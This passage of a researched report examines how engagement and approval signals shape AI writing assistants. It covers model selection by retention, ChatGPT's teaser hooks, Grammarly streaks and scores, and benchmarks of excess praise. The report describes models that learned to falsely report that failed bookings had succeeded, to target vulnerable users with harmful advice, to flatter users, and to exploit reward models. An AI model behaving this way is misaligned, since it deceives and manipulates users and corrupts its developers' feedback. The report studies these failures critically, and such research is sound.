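Version B wins, although it is the most flattering version and the least helpful. Nobody trained it to bring people back. Its flattery might have come from users' thumbs-up ratings, from examples written by cheerful contractors, or from chance. The company may believe it has chosen the most useful version, because people came back to it.

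B beats C whenever a point of flattery raises return visits more than half a point of helpfulness does. If it raises them less, C wins, so the most helpful version has the highest return score, as a defender of retention would expect. The most helpful version also wins if B is left out, because C beats A. A company could therefore protect its users by rejecting any candidate with a flattery score above 2 before the A/B test starts. OpenAI had no such check in April 2025.

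The effect builds up if engineers use each winner as the starting point for the next set of candidates, but this selection is still much weaker than training. Choosing one of eight versions provides no more information than three yes-or-no answers, while reinforcement learning uses scores for a vast number of separate answers. An A/B test is therefore unlikely to create an elaborate habit, but it can preserve one that training has already produced, which fits the employees' account of HH.

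### Chai's experiment with choosing replies

The clearest early demonstration comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of selection to single replies. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which they had trained further on novels and other literature.

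They then trained a much smaller model to predict how users would react to a reply. They trained it on the app's own records, so they did not need to pay anyone to judge the replies. A reply counted as engaging if the user carried on talking, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but it produced four possible replies to each user message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

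To measure the effect on retention, the researchers assigned groups of about 10,000 new users to different versions of the chatbot and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with a chatbot without the scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
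| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The differences in retention between the first row and the other two are too large to be due to chance, given a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Choosing replies that kept people talking led to longer conversations but a fairly small gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but the gain in retention was twice as large. A company that measures return visits may therefore end up with quite a different assistant from one that measures time spent.

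The summary by Irvine and colleagues says that conversations up to 70% longer translated into a retention gain of more than 30%, but in the test that produced that gain, conversations were only 16.8% longer. All the figures are relative, so a reader can't tell what share of users stayed. The published text also still has a placeholder X where some results should be.

The experiment shows that choosing between replies can raise retention, even with a model that is tiny by today's standards. The researchers did not check whether the winning replies were flattering, accurate or good for their readers, so the experiment doesn't show which quality of the replies was responsible.

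### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went further and changed the model itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated users and rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards answers that had received good ratings and away from those that had not, then repeated the process with the new version.

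The experiments covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with booking tickets, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and got worse as training continued.

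In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the background did not openly describe those users as gullible.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in data from standard safety training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model instead learned to talk users out of booking at all. Published tests for sycophancy often showed no change after training, and the extra safety data could improve a model's score without improving its behaviour.

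A writing assistant trained on clicks could plausibly learn the same kind of targeting. Someone who writes "I've worked on this novel for ten years and I'm terrified of showing it to anyone" is probably more likely to reward praise with a click than someone who asks for a line edit by noon. If the assistant flattered only the first kind of writer, a test using neutral requests would not reveal the flattery.

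Nobody has shown that this happens in a real writing product. Williams and colleagues did not use human users, and they describe the feedback in their risky-choices setting as unrealistic. In their main experiments, training also rewarded only approval, whereas OpenAI combines approval with signals for accuracy and safety.

### What Meta found with real users

Meta has since tried the idea on its own customers, training versions of its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). People use the reaction on only about one message in a thousand, often in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or their bond with the AI.

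The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. When the share of replies a user gave hearts to on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes users return, because people who already liked the product may have both given more hearts and stayed longer. But it does show how retention can influence training indirectly, since the company looks for a click that correlates with return visits and then trains the model to get more of those clicks.

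Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and compared three weights for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The larger gain was small in absolute terms, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Another model estimated the helpfulness scores, so they are a rough guide to what users experienced.

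The replies became more cheerful but not longer. The model started saying goodbye too often, because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends. In the version with the highest weight on hearts, 2.8% of replies contained the word "bye", up from 0.72% before. Some users who had typed nonsense got repeated farewells. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant warmer but less likely to prolong the conversation.

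*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Meta team, with engagement as its stated goal, developed 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team asked trained staff which replies were more engaging, trained a reward model on their choices, used it to improve the chatbot, and then ran a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them.

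The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, but some other abilities got worse. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a standard set of hard maths problems, compared with 68% for the Llama model it came from. Nie and colleagues consider this kind of loss acceptable in a social chat product, but point out that most assistants aim to be knowledgeable and truthful instead. Their engagement figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a writing assistant.

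Their twelfth version shows how such a process can fail even by its own standard. The reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but active users did 2.9% less with it. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and limited how far training could raise the score in later versions.

The team also decided against using thumbs-up clicks as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, and the team recognised this as the problem OpenAI had run into with ChatGPT. They still used predicted clicks to help choose which replies to train on. They also still judged a version's success by engagement, and a seven-day test cannot show whether people tire of a more flattering character after three months.

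### How much of the flattery comes from users' approval

A model can be sycophantic before any customer has used it, so sycophancy alone is weak evidence of a commercial motive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse. In that analysis, the effect depends on whether answers that endorse the user's belief receive a higher average reward than answers that don't.

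The same reasoning can be applied to praise for the dull short story. Let p be the share of the model's answers that praise it before this stage of training. The first small step of training changes that share in proportion to:

p · (1 − p) · (average reward for praise − average reward for frankness)

Suppose 30% of answers praise the story and 70% are frank. If praise scores 0.7 on average and frankness scores 0.6, the result is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.021. This is positive, so praise becomes more common. If frank answers scored higher, praise would become rarer. If the model never praised the story, the result would be zero, because training would have no praise to reinforce.

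The formula therefore does not explain where the first flattering answers come from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose makers publish their full training process. It found that sycophancy arises mainly while the model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. If that is right, developers' choice of training material contributes more to sycophancy than users' taste for flattery does.

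*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes other findings that conflict with this and with each other. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only been trained to predict text, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. According to a comparison of 17 models, later training amplifies it.

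These results make it harder to blame the thumbs-up button for sycophancy in general. They do less to weaken OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update, because the flattery increased sharply from one version of GPT-4o to the next, and whatever GPT-4o had learned in its original training was already present in March, before the increase.

### The follow-up teasers of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company promised better conversational flow and fewer "unnecessary dead ends", and said the changes reflected user feedback.

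Four days later, people on Reddit were comparing answers that ended with a hook, according to MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. ChatGPT told a user who had asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut, that "one very specific mistake stylists make" could ruin one, but did not say what the mistake was. It offered another user a "life changing hack" that would take three minutes. Some people who asked for the promised information complained that it never came or did not exist.

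A writing assistant could withhold the edit itself. For example, it might end an answer about a cover letter by mentioning that a phrase in the second paragraph makes recruiters stop reading, without saying which phrase. If the assistant can identify the phrase, it should name it in that answer. Otherwise the writer has to send another message, which may count towards a daily cap.

Follow-up offers can be milder than this and still hold a user's attention. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes how ChatGPT gave a good explanation of heart valve surgery, then made four offers of more. One was a list of famous people who had had the operation, with the remark that "there are quite a few", and the writer lost half an hour reading about them. Telling ChatGPT to stop suggesting extras reduced the offers but did not end them.

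PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (11 March 2026), by contrast, expressed relief that ChatGPT had stopped ending its answers with questions such as whether the user would like to know more. OpenAI may have removed one kind of invitation around the time another became common.

After the complaints, OpenAI took steps to reduce what TechRadar called "teaser-style phrasing". It did not answer MediaCat UK's request for comment, and the magazine considered several possible explanations for the phrasing. Better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers, and OpenAI had begun testing adverts the month before. The new models were also better at long conversations, which might have led them to invite more questions. Or people in tests might have asked more questions after seeing such hooks, and selection could then have made the hooks more common without anyone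 asking for them.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users saw ChatGPT's flattery as a deliberate business decision to increase engagement and retention. One said the flattery was in the system prompt "on purpose". They may be right, but they were guessing from ChatGPT's behaviour and the company's incentive, and had not seen how the company made the decision.

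### A test without the system prompt

The best evidence on what causes the teasers is a small experiment, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. Its author, writing independently but about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sent questions directly to the models with no system prompt.

The author first asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers contained one. The author then put a random selection of general questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a language model checked the 864 answers for bait. It flagged three, but the author read them and judged that none was bait.

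None of the 450 answers contained a teaser, so the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.7%. The result for any one model is less precise. Only 126 of the 864 answers came from GPT-5.3 Chat, so its rate on the general questions could be as high as about 2.4%.

The author gives two further reasons for blaming the system prompt. First, the teasers seemed to appear in several models on the ChatGPT website at the same time, and they disappeared from all of them together. Second, they disappeared quickly. The author could still get one by asking about raking on 16 March but not on 17 March, which fits a change of instructions better than retraining.

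The teasers ended suddenly, which is good evidence that OpenAI could remove them without retraining a model. The evidence about how they began is weaker. Based on when people started posting about them on Twitter, the author estimated that they had begun only a few days earlier, but called this reconstruction speculative. The Reddit complaints date from 7 March, and both TechRadar and MediaCat UK connected the teasers with the new models released that month. If the teasers arrived with those models, training may have contributed more to them than the author thought.

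The experiment would also have been much stronger if the author had run the same models with ChatGPT's actual system prompt and the teasers had returned. Without that comparison, the cause could be anything that differs between the website and direct access, such as the exact model version, its memory of the user or other hidden instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that a related behaviour varies with how people reach a model, which is a reason to take such differences seriously. It also notes that most tests use direct access, which ordinary customers do not use.

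Training and the system prompt may both have contributed. The author acknowledges that reinforcement learning could have given the models a hidden tendency that a new instruction then brought out. A model with that tendency might respond to a harmless instruction to avoid dead ends by writing teasers, while a model without it might add a polite closing line.

The results also distinguish teasers from ordinary offers of help. With no system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do related work in 70.6% of its answers, GPT-5.3 Chat in 19% and Google's two models in about 6% to 7%. Because the models never received ChatGPT's system prompt, training probably produced these offers, and something on the website may have turned some of them into teasers. An offer can be useful, as when an assistant that has tightened a cover letter asks whether to shorten it to one page.

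None of this shows whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the teasers. The author thought they arose unexpectedly, but the same zeros would have appeared if an employee had written an instruction to end every answer with a hook, if someone had asked for smoother conversations and got teasers by accident, or if OpenAI had tested two prompts and kept the one that led people to send more messages. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the old and new prompts, the results of any A/B test between them, and staff's stated reasons for the change.

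## What do streaks, badges and writing scores reward?

A company can also influence how people write without changing the model, by giving them a score to raise or a weekly streak to maintain. Grammarly is the best case because it published its rules and people have shared the emails it sent them.

### Grammarly's weekly email

Grammarly sends its users a weekly report on their writing. In *Grammarly Insights 2.0*, Price announced a redesign that added badges, personal records and charts of the past four weeks. Price, who worked in marketing at the company, expected some readers to call it "a marketing gimmick".

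Users kept a streak by logging in and using any Grammarly product at least once a week, and a long enough streak earned them a badge. As the blogger Saloi pointed out, Grammarly's browser extension counts everything a person types in Chrome, so keeping a streak takes very little effort.

In July 2023, Grammarly's *You've reached a new weekly streak milestone!* (2023) congratulated one user on a 26-week streak with a "Half-Year Hero" badge. The table lists that user's figures alongside Price's definitions.

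| Figure | What Grammarly counted | This user's result | How it can improve when the writing doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streak | Consecutive weeks with some logged-in use | 26 weeks | Leave the extension switched on |
| Productivity | Words checked | 14,974, ahead of 84% of users | Upload an old document |
| Mastery | Alerts divided by words checked | 159 alerts, ahead of 59% | Upload an old document with few errors |
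| Vocabulary | Different words checked | 2,395, ahead of 89% | Write more |

Price acknowledged that old documents inflate the word count and that the extension may count text other people wrote. Grammarly told Rebelsky (2017), in *Fun with Grammarly*, that it had checked 1,229,709 of the professor's words in one week, a higher count than 99% of users had. An old document can also make a writer look more accurate. The user in the table had 10.6 alerts per thousand words, and uploading 10,000 words of old text that triggered no alerts would have cut that to 6.4.

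None of the four figures measures whether a reader understood the writing or whether it was better than last month's. The streak can even penalise improvement, because someone who learned to punctuate and so stopped using Grammarly would lose it.

The reports also carried upgrade offers. One older email, Grammarly's *Your Weekly Writing Update*, awarded a badge for a two-week streak and then told the user that the paid version had found "56 additional advanced mistakes". According to Salesforce's *8 Stories of Email Success*, people opened the weekly emails 5% more often than Grammarly's other campaigns, and Price credited the emails with an increase in paid accounts. Salesforce sells the software that sent the emails and gives no comparison with users who didn't get them, so this is evidence of what Grammarly wanted from the emails more than of what they achieved. Salesforce's *How Grammarly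 Sends 1.5 Billion Personalized Emails* treats the report as one stage of a customer's "lifecycle", along with welcome messages and the move to a paid plan.

The weekly report still exists in 2026, but the streaks and badges may not. Grammarly now lists the report's contents as productivity, accuracy, vocabulary, tone, total words and frequent mistakes, without mentioning streaks or badges. On the help site of Superhuman, the new name of Grammarly's parent company, Grammarly also describes the report and explains that it keeps statistics such as word counts linked to a user's account, but not the text itself unless the user saved it in Grammarly's editor.

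### Word goals and yearly recaps

Other companies reward writers for volume. ProWritingAid, a rival of Grammarly, held its first Novel November in 2025 and scheduled another for 2026. Participants try to write 50,000 words in a month, an average of 1,667 a day. According to ProWritingAid's *What is Novel November?*, they get daily emails, badges for word counts and a progress dashboard. Those who reach the target get a badge called "The Finisher". *What happens if I reach 50,000 words during Novel November?* includes the line "now's the perfect time to upgrade" for anyone on the free plan.

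A word target makes some sense for a first draft, when the writer mainly needs to get words down, but less for revision, when deleting a chapter might improve a novel and still move its writer further from the badge. Most participants fall well short of the target. ProWritingAid's *NovNov 2025 Recap* reports that the 68,000 writers who joined in 2025 wrote 353 million words. That is about 5,200 each, roughly a tenth of the target, although the average presumably includes many people who signed up and wrote little or nothing.

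Inkfluence AI, a small app for writing books with AI, requires only 100 words a day to maintain a streak and awards badges after 3, 7, 14 and 30 days in a row. Missing a day resets the count. Inkfluence AI's *How to see your writing streak and stats* tells users that "the longer you keep it going, the more there is to protect". The company doesn't explain whether AI-generated words count towards the 100, so users may be able to keep a streak without writing anything themselves.

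ChatGPT's yearly recap, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, measures people's use of the chatbot, not their writing. According to PCQuest's *What ChatGPT learned about you in 2025*, it shows people how many messages they sent and chats they started, along with a poem and some joke awards. Such figures don't always encourage more use. Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel…* (2025) is a first-person account by a user who learned they were in the top 1% for messages sent and took it as a sign that they needed to get outside more.

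### How a writer raises the document score

Grammarly also scores individual documents, and this score can affect the sentences themselves. The score in its editor compares a text with other users' documents with similar goals, based on word count and the number and type of problems detected. A score of 90 means that the text did better than 90% of them, according to Grammarly's *What is Performance and how is it calculated?* In a version sold to organisations, a text starts at 100% and loses a weighted amount for each possible improvement the software finds in correctness, clarity, engagement or delivery, according to Grammarly's *Writing Score API*. Both scores go up when Grammarly has fewer changes to suggest.

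Some teachers treat the score as a standard. University of Utah's *How to run a Grammarly Report* (2024) tells students that their score should be above 90 after corrections. If 90 means better than 90% of similar documents, at most one document in ten can meet that standard. The guide also warns that Grammarly can unnecessarily flag sentences with several technical terms, so a student stuck on 88 has a reason to simplify a sentence that was already right.

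The effect is easier to see in a paragraph. Suppose someone's short story contains this:

> I think my father was happy that summer. At least, he whistled. He whistled in the yard, and he whistled in the car, and I sort of believed, the way you do when you're nine, that nothing was going to happen to us.

Grammarly advises writers to cut hedging phrases such as "I think" and to remove redundant words. A checker that applied this advice strictly might make five suggestions: delete "I think", delete "At least, he whistled", merge the two places where he whistled, delete "sort of", and change "was going to" to "would". Accepting them all gives:

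> My father was happy that summer. He whistled in the yard and the car, and I believed, the way you do when you're nine, that nothing would happen to us.

If each suggestion takes three points off a score that starts at 100 (an invented weight), accepting all five raises the paragraph's score from 85 to 100 and cuts its length from 43 words to 30. The second version is tidier but worse, because it states the happiness as a fact. In the first, an adult looks back and doubts the memory, with only the whistling as evidence, and the reader starts to suspect that something did happen. The score cannot reflect this loss because there was nothing wrong with the original for a checker to find.

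The same advice works well on other kinds of writing. In Grammarly's own example, cutting "in advance" from "prepaying in advance" loses nothing. Its example of removing a hedge is less clear-cut, because turning "I feel like we could find space for one more person" into a plain statement that there could be space is an improvement only if the sender has checked. Barker found Grammarly's suggestions much poorer for fiction than for formal prose, as expected of a tool that favours plain, confident sentences.

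Barker also found that Grammarly's AI grader tended to focus on the instructor's speciality when it predicted a mark, so a student taught by an expert on Russian literature might lose marks for a Shakespeare essay that didn't mention Tolstoy. The tool would then offer to write the missing passage. A student who revised the essay to raise the predicted mark could easily get a lower mark from the instructor.

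Grammarly has other ways of encouraging people to accept its edits. Its recap of 2024, *You're the Wunderkind*, told users to "Keep accepting Grammarly's suggestions". For business customers, it calculates a team score based partly on how often employees accept its suggestions. A team that rejects bad suggestions would presumably score lower than one that accepts everything.

### What streak counters do to behaviour

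Good evidence on streaks comes from research on activities other than writing. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies in which people were more likely to continue an activity if a log showed them an intact streak than if it showed a broken one, even when they had done the same amount. The researchers argue that this happens because keeping the streak becomes a goal of its own. A broken streak put people off more when they blamed themselves for the break, and less when they had a chance to repair it.

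These studies compared intact streaks with broken ones, so they don't show whether a company gains overall from having a streak counter. It may get extra visits from people whose streaks survive but lose some people whose streaks end. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that streaks are "a win-win", because they help consumers do what they want to do and the engagement "means money for the business". That is reasonable when the streak counts something the person wants to do, such as running, but Grammarly's streak counted weeks of using Grammarly.

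In May 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, removed the streak counters from users' profiles without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) studied 433,138 developers before and after the change. Among streaks that lasted at least two weeks, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 went on past 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017.

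During streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days on which a developer made exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak alive, fell from 36% to 32%. Some developers had apparently been doing token work to protect their streaks. A writer might similarly open an app at 11.50 at night and type 100 aimless words to keep a streak going. Weekend work fell too, but only from 21.88% of contributions to 21.79% across all developers.

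The study had no comparison group that kept its counters, so some of the difference between the two years may have other causes. The counters also mattered less to people with a goal of their own. Some developers who had signed up for challenges to code for 100 days in a row gave up when the counters disappeared, but others carried on to day 100 without them, and many then stopped almost at once.

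### Rewards and creative work

In *Motivation and Creativity*, Amabile (1985) tested 72 people with a record of creative writing, most of them students. Each wrote two five-line poems. Before the second poem, one group spent five minutes ranking external reasons for writing, such as public recognition and the money in bestsellers. Another group ranked internal reasons, such as the pleasure of playing with words, and a third ranked nothing. Twelve poets independently rated the poems for creativity on a 40-point scale.

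The groups' first poems had scored about the same, between 18.2 and 18.8. On the second poem, the writers who had thought about external reasons averaged 15.74, against 18.78 for those who had ranked no reasons and 19.88 for those who had thought about internal reasons. Five minutes of thinking about recognition and money made the poems written just afterwards noticeably less creative. A weekly email that ranks a writer against strangers may direct their attention similarly, but nobody in the experiment received a badge or a score.

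Amabile cites other experiments that did involve rewards. In one, high-school students who expected a reward wrote less creative stories than volunteers did. In another, children told less creative stories when they had agreed to tell them for a reward. Amabile also cites studies of other activities in which rewards reduced people's later interest in something they had enjoyed. This loss of interest is the more serious worry for a writing app, since a person who has come to write for the streak may stop writing when it breaks.

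Pressure can still produce a lot of pages. In 1983 the psychologist Robert Boice published an experiment with academics who had trouble finishing their writing, and Krashen (2002) re-analysed the results in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*. Some wrote when they felt like it, then moved to a regular schedule with no quota or reward. Others started the same way, then had to write three pages a session or give $15 to an organisation they despised.

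| Condition | Pages a day | New ideas a day | New ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing when they felt like it | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Regular sessions | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Quota with a penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

Krashen favours regular sessions for two reasons. They tripled output with hardly any loss of ideas per page, and the academics under threat wrote barely more than their quota. But those academics still had more than twice as many ideas a day, which is arguably what a researcher should care about. Boice also asked people to list only their first four ideas each day, which may have made the most productive group look less inventive than it was.

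### When goals and feedback help

Boice's regular writers are the best argument for a modest writing tracker, but they met the experimenter every week as well as recording their pages. In a later study by Boice, one group wrote briefly each day and logged its time. A second group did the same, but Boice also visited twice a week to look at the charts. The second group wrote more than twice as many pages as the first, and over nine times as many as colleagues who carried on as usual. Answering to a person seems to have mattered a good deal, and an automated email may not be much of a substitute.

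Sword (2016), in *Write every day!*, gives reasons to be careful with all of Boice's results. Only 27 of the 42 volunteers finished the 1983 experiment, most of those who left blamed the nuisance of keeping records, and nobody has replicated it. Sword interviewed 100 successful academics and found that 12.8% wrote, or tried to write, every weekday. Logging time and words helped Sword, but several colleagues who tried the same routine gave it up and felt guilty. An app that resets the count after one missed day holds all its users to a routine that few of these academics followed.

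Learners often like these features. In *Gamification with Purpose* (2025), which covers learning in general rather than writing, people described progress bars, badges and feedback as motivating. One liked collecting badges because "they make my learning sessions longer". This person reported more engagement, but may or may not have learned more in the extra time. Another would not have used the app without feedback or correction. A writing assistant has the most to offer through correction, since it can explain a comma splice at the moment someone writes one, and it can do so without a streak.

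The language-learning app Duolingo gives users points, badges and streaks for completing exercises. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) is a case study of how users misuse these rewards. Its evidence is qualitative, so it is better for understanding how the misuse happens than for judging how common it is.

Research on writing supports regular practice and gives some reason to worry about external rewards, but it comes from small experiments that predate these products. The research on streaks is newer, but it concerns coding and consumer habits. A direct test would give a streak counter to randomly chosen users of a writing app, then several months later have editors judge all users' work without knowing who had the counter.

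### How the counters could reach the model

A streak or score changes what the user is trying to do, but it changes the model only if the company uses the resulting data to develop it. Grammarly's guides to its report and score don't describe any such use.

Scores could affect training in only a few steps, though. Suppose 100 writers see a suggestion to delete "I think". Forty accept because they agree with it, and another 20 because they want a higher score. The company's records show 60 acceptances. If its engineers treat acceptance as a reward signal, they will train the model to make a suggestion that most writers did not consider an improvement, and the next group of users will see more suggestions like it.

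Streaks could distort release tests in a different way, because people who come back only to protect a streak will come back whichever model they get. An A/B test of two models would still be a fair comparison, since both groups would have the same streak counter. But the more of these people there are, the smaller the difference in retention between a good model and a bad one, and the easier it is for the company to conclude that the worse model does no harm.

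## Do assistants overpraise people's writing?

Assistants probably do overpraise people's writing, but researchers have mostly tested this with exam questions, moral arguments and deliberately damaged stories, and seldom with drafts that people wrote for their own purposes.

Praise is a positive judgement of the writer, of how they worked or of what they produced. It often comes with agreement, validation and encouragement, which are different things. Suppose the writer of the dull short story says that the ending is its best part. If the assistant adopts that opinion, it is agreeing. If it says that anyone would be nervous about showing a story to strangers, it is validating a feeling. If it urges the writer to try another draft, it is encouraging them. Unlike praise, validation and encouragement leave open whether the story is any good.

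An assistant can do any of these without the others. It might disagree with the writer about a story's ending and still call the story brilliant, and a test that measured only agreement would score that answer as frank.

### How to measure excess praise

In June 2026, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, proposed a measure of excess praise called SyPr.

The calculation begins with observed praise. A language model labels any praise in each sentence of the response as being about the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It also rates how strong each piece of praise is, and the researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A plain "That's correct" gets a low score. They then add up the scores separately for person, process and outcome.

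Warranted praise depends on the quality of the work, V, and the person's expected ability, E, which both run from 0 to 1. The difference between them is Δ = V − E, and the formula is:

W = 3.2154 / (1 + e^(1.3351 − 4.2306Δ))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises as people do better than expected but never goes above about 3.2. The researchers based its constants on their own judgements of whether the praise in a set of real responses was excessive.

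Excess praise is the praise in the response minus the praise the work deserved, or zero if the difference is negative. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess praise for each of the three targets.

The table applies the formula to the dull short story. All values except the constants are invented. The assistant calls the story compelling (strength 0.7) and its prose beautifully controlled (0.6), so observed outcome praise is 1.3.

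| | Experienced novelist | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the story (V) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected ability (E) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference (Δ) | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Observed praise | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Warranted praise (W) | 0.22 | 1.55 |
| Excess praise | 1.08 | 0 |

SyPr counts the same praise for the same story as flattery when the writer is the novelist but as acceptable when the writer is the beginner. This matches how most teachers talk to students, but it limits what SyPr can detect. When the researchers fitted the formula, the quality of the work mattered only through its difference from expected ability. A beginner who is told that the story is compelling may send it to a magazine, whose editors will make no allowance for inexperience. The assistant's reply would pass the test even though it misled the beginner about whether to submit the story.

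### What the measure found

The researchers tested four models on 13,200 cases each. Each case involved a user whose background was stated or implied, such as a child, an engineer or a professor. The user answered a question in maths, chemistry or economics, made a moral argument, or presented a vague sentence as a profound idea of their own.

| Model | Responses with any praise | Responses with excess praise |
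|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |

The rate of overpraise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of moral arguments but only 0.3% of chemistry answers. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of moral arguments, and DeepSeek V4 Flash overpraised 67.7%. In one case, a user speaking as a therapist gave a shallow justification for a moral choice, and Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". Chemistry answers are right or wrong, which makes them harder to overpraise in this way. Short stories, like moral arguments, have no answer key, so the rates for them are probably closer to those for moral arguments.

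Models overpraise partly because they give nearly everyone a similar amount of praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by how much praise they deserved. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12 across the three targets combined, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. By this measure, GPT-5.4 overpraised weak work and underpraised outstanding work. Writers may therefore be unable to tell from an assistant's reply that their work is exceptional.

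Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate of excess praise from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen, from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude. The researchers also report a rise for GPT-5.4, from 7.1% to 15.2%, but those figures are doubtful. Messages with and without the question each made up half of the cases, so the two rates should average to the model's overall rate of 15.1%, as they do for the other three models.

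SyPr matches human judgement fairly well. Given one response that the researchers considered excessive and one that they considered acceptable, SyPr scores the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. The figure was 70% for GPT-5.4 when the researchers asked it to judge directly, and 76% for an older measure of validation and indirectness. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, then labelled responses without any training in the method. SyPr's scores matched their labels 84% of the time on the same kind of comparison.

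The teachers agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and less with the researchers, scoring 0.45 on average. People can recognise excess praise, but they disagree about how much is too much. The ranking of the two best models also depends on who is judging. SyPr ranks Claude ahead of GPT-5.4, but human annotators found excess praise in 18.6% of Claude's responses and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, a difference well within the margin of error.

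Newer models have since replaced these four, and none of the tasks involved a user's draft. Tests of current models are mostly informal. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist tried five times to make ChatGPT flatter and agree, and the results did not support users' complaints that it was as sycophantic as ever. Five attempts are too few to establish a rate, though, and an assistant that overpraises one story in six could pass all five. Vennemeyer and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run the same test on the latest models.

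### What happens when the work is the user's own

A simpler test, closer to what writers do, is to show a model a piece of work and check whether its feedback changes when the user says something about the work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) introduced this test and found that models gave more favourable feedback when users said the work was theirs.

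Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test in November 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini, using arguments, mathematical work and poems. They collected feedback on each piece with and without a comment from the user, and used GPT-4o to judge which feedback was more positive. If the comment made no difference, the feedback with the comment would be judged more positive in about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. The table shows how often it was, for the ordinary model and for the same model instructed by a system prompt to put accuracy before agreement.

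| What the user said about the work | Ordinary model | Model told to prioritise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
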